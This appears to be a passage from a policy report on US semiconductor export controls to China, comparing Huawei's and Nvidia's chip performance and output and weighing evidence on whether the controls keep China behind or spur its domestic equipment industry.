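Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is three to four years behind Nvidia in chip performance and expects it to stay that far behind until at least 2030. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted growth trends to the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025. They found that, for the best chip of each year, speed at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.32 years. At that rate, a chip three to four years behind is 4.8 to 8.2 times slower, which agrees reasonably well with the gap of five to seven times.

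The trend also reflects improvements in AI chips other than smaller transistors. In 2017, Nvidia introduced specialized circuits for the matrix arithmetic that AI models use, and these account for much of the gain. A follower can copy such improvements without better lithography. Huawei's latest designs include some of them, such as support for lower-precision arithmetic.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also report gaps of 23.6 and 3.54 times, but those figures compare Nvidia's B300 with the best chip Nvidia could sell to China (first the H20, then the H200), not with Chinese chips.

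Forecasts for 2027 show a wider gap. McGuire compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published roadmaps and calculated that Nvidia's best chip, five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025, would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Epoch AI's figure for 2027 is 17.5 times. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to TSMC's 3 nm process, which is about twice as dense as SMIC's N+3, so the manufacturing lag will account for more of the difference than it does now.

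At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's work, puts Huawei's new target at a sevenfold improvement over two generations, compared with fourfold in the full report, but still expects Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia.

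### The gap in total computing power

A country's computing power depends on how many chips it has and how good they are. Both estimates below multiply the number of chips each company makes by the theoretical performance of each chip.

| Estimate | Year | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 2025 | 400,000 | 4.5 million | Under 3% |
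| McGuire, high case | 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| McGuire, high case | 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Under 4% |
| McGuire, median case | 2027 | 2 million | 10.1 million | 1% |
| McGuire, high case | 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total computing power for 2026 at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, about 26 times as much. One H100-equivalent is the theoretical performance of a single Nvidia H100. Nvidia makes four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is between six and seven times as powerful.

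The number of chips Huawei makes is very uncertain. For 2025, McGuire cites estimates ranging from 200,000, by the US Commerce Department, to 400,000, by people familiar with Huawei's plans. McGuire's high case of 800,000 was meant to be implausibly generous, but Epoch AI later adopted the same number as its estimate for that year. If Epoch AI is right, the earlier public estimates were at most half the true number. Even if the 3% figure were doubled, Huawei would still be far behind.

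Both estimates only approximate a comparison of China with the United States. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce, so including its domestic rivals would raise the Chinese total by about a quarter. The American total leaves out AI chips designed by Google and AMD but includes Nvidia chips that go to customers in other countries. Imports also add to China's computing power. If all of the roughly 880,000 US chips that Washington approved for China by May 2026 had been H200s and had arrived, they would have matched the computing power of Huawei's estimated output for the year.

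Del Sozzo and colleagues also give Huawei's share as 5.3% in 2025 and 2.2% in 2027. These figures come from earlier published work and closely match McGuire's high case, so they don't add independent support.

### Making more chips

The simplest way to compensate for weaker chips is to make more of them. To match Nvidia's output in 2026, Huawei would need about 46 million Ascend 950s. A standard wafer has room for about 143 dies of that size. At the illustrative yield of 35%, 50 of them would work, enough for 25 finished chips at two dies each. Huawei would need about 150,000 wafers a month, which is more than even China's reported target for the next two years. In February 2026, China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers a month of its most advanced chips.

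By the same arithmetic, the roughly one million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 need only about 3,600 wafers a month. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips compete for the remaining wafers, but the low figure suggests that something other than wafer supply is currently holding Huawei back.

The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) had already identified it as the bottleneck in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. McGuire says their firm, SemiAnalysis, thought Huawei could make up to 1.5 million AI dies in 2025 but had enough HBM to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

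Huawei has relied on a stockpile. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production that year breaks down by source of memory:

- **750,000 chips** use a slower type of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity.
- **430,000 chips** are older 910Cs, which use the foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in during 2025.
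- **240,000 chips** use Chinese HBM.
- **80,000 chips** use HBM smuggled in during 2026, by a very rough estimate.

The largest group shows how a designer can work around a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An AI model first processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which requires reading its memory over and over. Huawei sells one version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory for the first stage and saves its HBM for another version that handles the second.

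Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is growing quickly. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei in 2026, and that this ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. But Nvidia will also get more computing power out of each gigabyte of memory, so the computing power Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone would still be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provide, which Epoch AI considers implausible, would raise Huawei's share to 11% of Nvidia's total.

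In Epoch AI's most favourable case for 2030, China makes 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of the year and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei might then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026 but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Larger packages and larger systems

Huawei can also put more silicon into each chip. SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the improvement Huawei plans by 2028 has to come from larger dies, more dies in each package, or design changes. Larger packages are harder to assemble, and when one fails, the factory loses everything inside it. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too.

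Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding, the stacking method in its newest phone processor, in its AI chips until 2030. Stacking is much easier with small chips. If 70% of phone-sized dies work, about half of two-die stacks will have two working dies. With 800-square-millimetre dies and the same defect density, only one or two stacks in a hundred would. Testing the dies before bonding them avoids some of this waste, but the large dies would still be expensive. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, denser chips in 2028.

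Huawei is more competitive in connecting chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and its new SuperPoD is designed to link 8,192. On paper, one SuperPoD can do as much 8-bit arithmetic as about 25 racks of B300s.

The weakness of Huawei's SuperPoD is the speed at which distant chips can exchange data. Any chip in an Nvidia rack can communicate with any other at full speed. In a SuperPoD, 64 chips share a rack, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects eight pods. Messages between pods share connections, which can become congested. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how serious the congestion is. The system suits AI models that programmers can divide into many parts, as long as most of the communication stays between neighbouring chips.

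Linking chips together doesn't increase the number available. McGuire calculated that even in the high case, Huawei could make only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks.

### Using more electricity

China is well placed to compensate by using more electricity. McGuire, who argues for keeping strict export controls, concedes that China matches or surpasses the United States in electricity generation.

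By a rough calculation, the extra electricity that older chips need is a modest expense compared with the price of new chips. A data centre that supplies 100 megawatts to B300s could run about 91,000 of them, since each draws up to 1,100 watts. At Epoch AI's approximate price of $40,000 each, they would cost $3.6 billion. If chips two generations behind needed 2.3 times as much power for the same work, the extra electricity would cost about $68 million a year at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. That is about 2% of the price of the B300s each year.

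A follower four years behind in chip design as well as manufacturing would pay more for electricity. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the best chips' performance per watt doubled every 1.57 years, so chips from four years earlier use almost six times as much electricity for the same work. Even then, the extra electricity would cost about $255 million a year, or 7% of the price of the B300s. These figures leave out cooling, buildings and power lines, and a site may not be able to get six times as much power. But China as a whole is much more likely to run short of chips than of electricity.

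### Old chips in new weapons

A weapon's computer often has a fixed job, such as processing a radar signal within a certain time. Once a chip can do that job, a faster one brings little benefit unless the designers give the computer more to do.

The F-22 fighter is the best-known example of an advanced weapon that relied on old chips. Its avionics, which handle communications, navigation and identification, used an Intel i960MX processor with 0.8-micron features. GAO reported in 2002 that the processor ran at 20 megahertz and could perform at most 5 to 10 million operations a second. Intel had stopped producing it commercially in 1999, and the aircraft was still in preproduction testing three years later. By then, factories in China could make chips at least four generations more advanced than the F-22's processor.

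The Defense Department regarded the ability to make chips finer than 0.7 micron as critical to the military, yet the processor in the newest American fighter was too old to have features that fine.

The F-22 had been in development for a decade, and long projects tend to lock in the chips available when engineers settled the design. A lag of two generations, or about four years, is shorter than that. A country with slightly older chips but a faster development process could put the more modern processor into service first.

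Chip factories can still matter to the military despite this example. A senior Defense Department official told the US-China Commission in January 2002 that China was concentrating on "pockets of excellence", including long-range precision strikes and air defence. The official expected Chinese chips to improve phased-array radar, an advanced type that uses many small fixed antennas to steer a beam electronically in a fraction of a second and track missiles.

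GAO noted that China's new foundries would make custom chips for any customer, including the military. A two-generation lag does not remove that advantage.

Chips were also only one of the obstacles. The defence experts GAO consulted said that China's arms industry had trouble making complex systems work together, and that its rigid hierarchy discouraged different branches from collaborating. Their assessment is almost 25 years old and is weak evidence about the industry today, but better chips alone are still not enough to produce better weapons.

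### Which military uses need advanced chips

The current case for controls depends much more on AI and large-scale computing. The military uses that the Commerce Department cited in 2022 need advanced chips in different ways.

The newest AI chips are not always better for physics simulations, including those of nuclear explosions. Such simulations generally need 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than AI models require. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's 64-bit performance peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then declined as the company devoted more of each chip to AI. In 2025 AMD's best chip was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic. The sevenfold gap between the B300 and the Ascend 950 at 4-bit arithmetic is therefore a poor measure of how far China is behind in simulating weapons.

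AI on board a drone or missile depends more on energy, because its computer has to run on limited power and stay cool in a small space. By TSMC's figures, a 5 nm chip can do only about 43% as much work as a 2 nm chip on the same power. An engineer could use a smaller AI model or a heavier battery, but either would reduce accuracy, range or payload. The manufacturing lag affects weapons most directly here, and larger data centres can't make up for it if the weapon has to operate without a reliable radio link.

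For AI in data centres, the military's share matters as well as the national total. One per cent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026 would be about 8,800 H100-equivalents. DeepSeek reportedly developed its influential models on a few thousand H800s, which are H100s with slower connections between chips. If the Chinese government gave its armed forces priority, they could have that much computing power while almost all of the shortage fell on civilian companies.

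A cluster of that size would not stay near the frontier for long. McGuire estimates that the computing power used to train a leading AI model has multiplied by 4.2 each year since 2018, or by nearly 18 every two years. If military advantage comes from having the best general-purpose model or running very many copies at once, China's total supply of computing power becomes a real constraint. Neither McGuire nor Epoch AI separates military from civilian use, so their estimates cannot show how much computing power the Chinese armed forces need or whether they are short of it.

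## Arguments for and against controls that rest on the gap

SMIC was two generations behind TSMC in 2019 and again in 2024, and has since fallen three behind. Supporters of export controls cite this record as proof that controls hold China back, and opponents cite it as proof that they change little, but the record alone can't settle the question. The case for controls is strongest for machines that only one company makes, above all EUV lithography machines, and weakest for simpler equipment such as etching machines, where Chinese companies were already improving and now have customers who fear losing their foreign suppliers.

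### Denied equipment keeps the gap open

The American Enterprise Institute argues that the ban on EUV sales has worked, because China has only 1–2% of the chipmaking capacity of the United States and its partners. It blames China's progress on the older immersion machines that governments left on sale. Chinese companies bought 70% of those ASML sold in 2024. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* extends the argument to chipmaking equipment in general, saying that the United States never comprehensively denied it to China.

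In that broad form, the argument is almost impossible to refute, because its supporters can treat a stall in China's progress as evidence that controls work and an advance as evidence that they have loopholes. A claim about one type of machine is easier to test. DUV machines can print 7 nm chips but need more and more exposures beyond that, so a chipmaker without EUV should slow down at about that point, and SMIC did. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president, said in October 2023 that SMIC should be able to reach 5 nm with the equipment it already had. Three years later, no public teardown has found a 5 nm chip from SMIC.

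The main reply is that chipmaking is hard with or without controls. Gregory Allen supports controls, but in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* he concludes from Bernstein's figures that the complexity of each part of the industry predicts China's progress better than the strictness of the controls. SMIC might have struggled at 5 nm even with EUV machines, although they would have made it easier.

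The apparent effect of the ban also depends on the unit used to measure the gap. SMIC is only about one doubling behind TSMC in transistor density, so much of the damage from the ban must be in yield and cost, for which there are no reliable public figures.

### Small gaps between chips multiply

Chris McGuire bases his case for strict controls on Huawei's total output of computing power, which is only a few per cent of Nvidia's because Huawei makes fewer AI chips and each one is weaker.

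The manufacturing gap accounts for little of this difference, and Huawei's main shortage is memory. The calculation is therefore a good argument for controls on memory and total chip supply, but a weak one for keeping the gap at any particular number of generations.

Some critics doubt that total computing power is the right thing to compare. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) cites Jeffrey Ding's argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries gain more from using a technology throughout their economies than from developing it first. But widespread use of AI also requires processors, and the American Enterprise Institute says that Chinese AI companies have far too few to serve their models to the global public.

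A larger number of weaker chips can also do the same work. An expert quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study comparing today's controls with those of the Cold War, estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800s to train a model that an American company could train on 1,000 H100s. At that ratio, a well-funded company faces only an added expense, but a country with a limited supply of chips can run only a third as many projects.

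Del Sozzo and colleagues see little current or historical evidence that performance gaps created by controls last long. The forecasts by McGuire and Epoch AI suggest that the gap will last, at least until 2028. According to the Internet Governance Project, the debate has already moved from whether controls can contain China to how long they can delay it.

### Some machines have no substitute

ASML makes every EUV machine and, according to the American Enterprise Institute, accounts for 90% of immersion DUV shipments. A chipmaker that cannot buy from ASML has almost no other source for these machines. In etching, by contrast, the Chinese company AMEC makes machines that, according to the R Street Institute, have qualified for TSMC's 7 and 5 nm production lines. If the United States blocks the sale of a comparable machine, the American seller may lose more than the Chinese buyer.

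Even when no other machine can replace a lithography system, chipmakers may have another way to make the same chips. Multi-patterning on DUV machines replaced EUV at 7 nm, at a higher cost. Chinese chipmakers also stocked up before the rules tightened. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* found that the average price of the lithography systems China imported rose by more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024, while the average price of ASML's non-EUV machines rose by about 20% worldwide. China was buying much more advanced models than before.

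A ban on sales does nothing about machines already in China. The American Enterprise Institute therefore wants governments to stop ASML from servicing them. That would test how much Chinese engineers have learned about running the machines on their own.

This argument depends more on the lag of chips made entirely with Chinese equipment than on SMIC's lag, which reflects what China can do with ASML's machines.

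### Controls push China to build its own equipment

The R Street Institute argues that American controls "created" the recent surge in Chinese chipmaking equipment. The number of Chinese companies among the world's 20 largest equipment makers rose from one in 2022 to four in 2025, when Naura ranked fifth. China's government has also told chipmakers that they must buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers if they want state approval.

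Controls could encourage Chinese companies to buy domestic products, according to Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Beijing had pressed them to do so for decades, with poor results, because foreign products were usually better. The threat of being cut off gave the companies their own reason to switch.

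Allen replies that the policy is older than the controls. A Chinese government roadmap from September 2015 set targets for domestic equipment, including immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. In Allen's figures, research spending at China's eight largest listed equipment makers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. But those figures omit Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which publish no accounts. Huawei's move into equipment is one of the most likely responses to the controls, so leaving it out could hide part of their effect.

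The available estimates of Chinese suppliers' share of their home market rise faster after 2023:

| Year | Chinese suppliers' share of China's equipment market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Under 8% | *Balancing the Ledger* |
| 2023 | 9.6%, or 15% by Bernstein's estimate | Allen |
| 2024 | 25% | Shivakumar and colleagues |
| 2025 | 35% | Shivakumar and colleagues |

These estimates may define the market differently, which could explain part of the jump from 2023 to 2024. Allen was writing in November 2024, before the rise to 35%.

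If Chinese suppliers had sold no more in 2025 than in 2024, their share could have risen by as much as it did only if foreign sales had fallen by 38%. Some drop in foreign sales was likely, because Chinese chipmakers had stockpiled foreign machines. But Chinese suppliers were also growing quickly. Rhodium Group found that combined sales at the five largest listed ones had risen at an annual rate of at least 30% in each of the nine quarters before December 2024.

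Shivakumar and colleagues say the 2025 share beat a government target of 30%. Allen, however, describes the roadmap's 30% target as applying to equipment used in 20–14 nm processes. Shivakumar's team thinks the recent gains probably came from older processes, so China may have missed this harder target.

In 2019, when no significant US controls applied to the memory maker YMTC, fear of them led it to start removing American equipment from its supply chain. The campaign occupied more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers. This supports the critics' view that controls on some companies drive others to find domestic suppliers. It also supports Allen's view that relaxing the controls now would not reverse the process, because Chinese buyers would expect the controls to return.

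Open trade can help Chinese suppliers too. Before October 2022, foreign equipment makers helped Chinese factories with planning, repairs and sometimes contract research on advanced processes, according to Allen's industry sources. American companies could also sell parts and expertise to Chinese equipment makers.

The best causal evidence comes from an earlier rule, the 2007 US restrictions on goods for military use in China. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with companies that had imported only goods the Commerce Department had dropped from its draft list.

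The controls restricted supply. Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and imports from all countries fell by 55.4%, so suppliers in other countries replaced only part of the loss. The affected companies then raised research spending by 49% and patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their related patent applications.

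The study has two limitations. Commerce chose which goods to drop partly by whether other countries sold them, so the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues did adjust for the companies' earlier growth and research. Patents are also a poor measure of whether a company can build a better machine. Factories in China were about one generation behind in 2007 and, by one later account, two behind in 2014. The extra patents, which covered far more than chipmaking, did not close that gap.

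Sanctioned companies can suffer even if they become more inventive. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that being put on the Entity List cut a Chinese company's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%, but had no significant effect on its solvency. China may also learn less from American companies. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that US patent applications in China fell by 12–40% in restricted fields compared with unrestricted ones.

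The two sides are partly talking about different gaps. Controls can keep SMIC further behind TSMC while helping Naura catch up with its American competitors.

### Lost sales and foreign rivals

Chip companies pay for research out of revenue, and China is one of their largest markets. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), a report by the US technology think tank ITIF, models a complete and sudden end to American chip sales to China. American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year, and their research spending would fall by 24%, or $14 billion. ITIF expects most of the lost sales to go to rivals in allied countries, with about $62 billion going to companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan, and only $9 billion to Chinese companies.

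Boston Consulting Group had earlier forecast that a complete ban would cost American companies 37% of their revenue, and that keeping the restrictions already in place at the time would cost them 16%, according to CSIS's *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling*. The actual controls have been much narrower than a complete ban, so neither ITIF's estimate nor the 37% figure describes what has happened.

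Allen found that the three largest American equipment makers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, increased their revenue faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figures are partly estimated. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 American and allied chip companies and found no substantial evidence of harm.

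These results are less reassuring than they look. Chinese chipmakers were buying early because they expected stricter rules, so some of the revenue would otherwise have come in later years. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that broad, unilateral controls "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to design American equipment out of their factories. Companies told CSIS researchers in 2025 that their sales in China were still growing, but much more slowly than they would have without these efforts. That may be true, but nobody can observe the sales they would otherwise have made.

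Individual suppliers have also lost money. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, found that American suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers once those customers came under controls, and that the suppliers' profits, market value and employment fell.

In August 2024 the analyst Paul Triolo called American equipment makers the "biggest losers", because their Dutch and Japanese competitors faced lighter rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War* (2024). Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, tested this idea with monthly trade data up to August 2024. They compared exports of controlled products to China with exports of unaffected products and to other destinations:

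| Exports to China | Estimated effect of US controls |
|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | −21% |
| Equipment from the United States | No significant change |
| Equipment from other producing countries | +66% |
| Equipment from the European Union | +139% |
| Equipment from Japan | +65% |

Other countries sold more equipment after the US controls, but that does not prove they took sales from American companies. American equipment exports did not fall significantly, and much of the equipment Europe sells comes from ASML, whose lithography machines have few American competitors.

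American companies made some of the sales counted as foreign. Allen found that the three American companies' equipment sales in China were 1.1 times US equipment exports to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. The companies had moved production and shipping to places such as Singapore, partly to avoid rules that applied only to goods leaving the United States. Bonnet and colleagues count a machine that an American company ships from Singapore as a Singaporean export. The United States lost factory work in these cases, but the companies kept the revenue.

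Allen's most general reply is to imagine selling American nuclear submarines to China. The sales would bring in money for research and might reduce China's need to build its own submarines, yet nobody thinks they would increase America's lead. The comparison shows that revenue isn't always worth more than secrecy. It fits less well for chipmaking equipment, which has huge civilian markets and is also sold by other countries.

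Lost revenue would affect the N-2 gap mainly by slowing the leader. If equipment makers did less research, TSMC's next process might arrive later and SMIC would have less catching up to do. Lost sales of finished chips would hurt American designers but affect TSMC's manufacturing less directly.

### A lag that is good enough for the military

*Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that the Soviet Union lagged the United States in technology from the 1970s onwards but was still a dangerous military opponent. China could likewise develop military technology that is "good enough to compete" without the most advanced chips. The F-22, which uses an old processor, supports this view.

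The argument is convincing for jobs with fixed computing requirements, but weaker for large AI models and battery-powered drones. In both cases, the designer needs to know whether the available chip can do the job. The number of generations behind the leader doesn't determine this, because TSMC's progress doesn't change what the available chip can do.

The Chinese military can also use imported chips. The state-run China Academy of Engineering Physics, which is under US restrictions, obtained Intel and Nvidia chips in the 7–14 nm range. Versions of some of them were on sale on the shopping site Taobao. A laboratory that needs a few hundred chips can get them through such channels far more easily than an AI company that needs a hundred thousand. Controls based on China's manufacturing lag therefore put more pressure on large commercial users than on small military ones.

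### What CoCom achieved

*Hard Then, Harder Now* describes three recurring problems with CoCom, the West's Cold War export-control group. Its controls spread to more and more goods, the Soviet Union obtained many of those goods anyway, and enforcement caused bitter disputes between allies.

In the 1980s the US Defense Department wanted to keep export controls on personal computers even though thousands of shops sold them. CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s. The Soviet Union assigned about 1,000 intelligence officers to stealing technology. In the best-known breach, Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling equipment that made its submarines quieter. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar machines.

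The Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Critics of controls can point to the lost years, while supporters can point to the lead that remained. At the pace of the later 1980s, that lead equaled about two generations, the same margin that US officials later tried to keep over China.

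Neither side should put much weight on those numbers. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export-control work, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years. That is hard to reconcile with a lead of 10–12 years shortly before. The size of the gap depended heavily on how people measured it, as it does now.

The Soviet economy also struggled to use the technology it acquired, because factory managers had production quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process. Chinese companies face strong competition and have been much better at adopting foreign technology, so they should benefit more from any leak. However, *Hard Then, Harder Now* overstates their success when it credits SMIC with making 5 nm chips.

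The EUV ban has an advantage over CoCom's controls because the Netherlands can stop EUV sales on its own, whereas a Soviet buyer could look for a milling machine in several countries. CoCom's history is therefore a better guide to controls on etching and deposition equipment, which several countries make, than to the EUV ban.

### Why a constant gap fits both explanations

A constant gap could mean that controls kept SMIC from catching up, or that they had no effect and SMIC and the leading chipmaker advanced at the same rate. To tell which is true, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without controls.

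SMIC's progress slowed after the October 2022 controls, as their supporters would expect. The transistor density of its chips rose by 1.4 doublings between its 14 nm process of 2019 and its first 7 nm chips in 2022, or nearly half a doubling a year. The next improvement, from N+2 to N+3, added only 0.29 of a doubling in about two years.

But TSMC also advanced slowly, with no controls in its way. From its 5 nm process in 2020 to its 2 nm process in 2025, it gained between 0.7 and 1.2 doublings, or 0.15 to 0.24 a year. SMIC's recent pace is at the bottom of that range. SMIC is no longer faster than TSMC, even though a follower can usually buy machines that the leader has already proved, as factories in China did when they caught up in the late 1990s. The loss of access to EUV is a plausible reason, but two improvements by one company are very little evidence.

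The choice of unit can reverse the trend. Measured in named generations, SMIC's lag grew from two in 2019 to three in 2026. Measured in density, it shrank from about 1.7 doublings to between 1.0 and 1.5, a range that reflects uncertainty about the density of TSMC's 2 nm process. A supporter of controls can accurately cite the first trend, and an opponent the second.

The United States never controlled equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates that market. Naura makes machines for both solar cells and chips. In chipmaking, Chinese companies supply 40% of the domestic market for etching and thin-film deposition equipment but very little of the lithography equipment. Lithography equipment is also by far the hardest to copy, so this difference doesn't by itself show that controls work. A fair test would compare machines that are similarly hard to copy but subject to different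 controls.

Two studies, one by Liu and colleagues and the other by Bonnet and colleagues, compare controlled products with uncontrolled ones. They measure patents, research spending and trade, but not the quality of Chinese machines or the generation of chips those machines can make.

**Logic and memory.** China's main DRAM maker, CXMT, is about three generations behind the newest memory chips, as SMIC is in logic. SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, while CXMT was still not on it after a large expansion of the list in December 2024, according to Rhodium Group. The companies' similar lags despite this difference suggest that controls are not the main cause. But CXMT can't buy EUV machines either, the 2022 rule also covers advanced DRAM, and a generation of memory is not the same size as a generation of logic. Data on many companies over several years would make the comparison far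 more useful.

### Who gains from a large or small estimate

Officials who impose controls benefit from evidence of a large gap. In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said that Chinese technology was "years behind" and that controls were working. People who want tighter controls have reasons to stress both that the gap is large and that it may not last. The American Enterprise Institute, for example, calls the EUV ban a success and also warns, without contradicting itself, that China is catching up faster than policymakers expected.

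American equipment makers benefit if people believe China can already make or buy machines like theirs, since controls on such machines achieve little. Claims of rapid progress attract customers and investors to Chinese companies, but they can also attract new restrictions, and a company seeking subsidies may prefer to look further behind.

An interested party can still be right, as the equipment makers' trade association was in 2014 about Chinese etching machines. Teardowns and customs records let outsiders check such claims without trusting whoever made them.

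### Controls that are too strict or too loose

*Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains*, by Jiho Yoon and colleagues (2026), uses game theory, which models how each side chooses its best response to the other, to study how strict controls should be. Ansari (2026) summarizes the result in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, writing that controls that are too strict encourage the target to innovate, while controls that are too loose let it get around them.

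Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese chipmaker needs ten etching machines that normally cost $100 million each. It could help a domestic supplier develop one for $600 million and then pay $80 million per machine, for a total of $1.4 billion.

- **Loose controls:** buying through intermediaries raises the price to $110 million per machine. Ten cost $1.1 billion, so the chipmaker evades the controls.
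- **Strict controls:** evasion raises the price to $150 million per machine. Ten cost $1.5 billion, so the chipmaker pays for the domestic machine.

Once the domestic machine exists, each additional one costs $80 million, less than the original price of the foreign machine, so lifting the controls at that point won't bring the customer back.

If developing the machine cost $10 billion, as it might for advanced lithography, ten smuggled machines would cost only half as much, even at $500 million each. Stricter controls would then impose a heavy cost on the chipmaker without making a domestic machine worthwhile for it. A government that wants independence at any price might pay for one anyway, and China's EUV programme suggests that China will.

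The blog post *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China* recommends a middle course of narrow controls, coordinated with the Netherlands and Japan, that keep China about two generations, or two to four years, behind. The result from Yoon and colleagues gives some support to moderation, but it doesn't show that two generations is the right lag.

Allen reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that half measures bring most of the drawbacks of strict controls, including China's drive for self-reliance, with few of the benefits. This would be correct if China were already doing everything it could to replace foreign equipment, since stricter controls could not provoke it further. The rise in Chinese suppliers' market share to 35% in 2025, if accurate, suggests that China could still have done more when Allen wrote. Allen's argument is much stronger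 for EUV machines, since China was already working on a replacement and has yet to make a chip with one.
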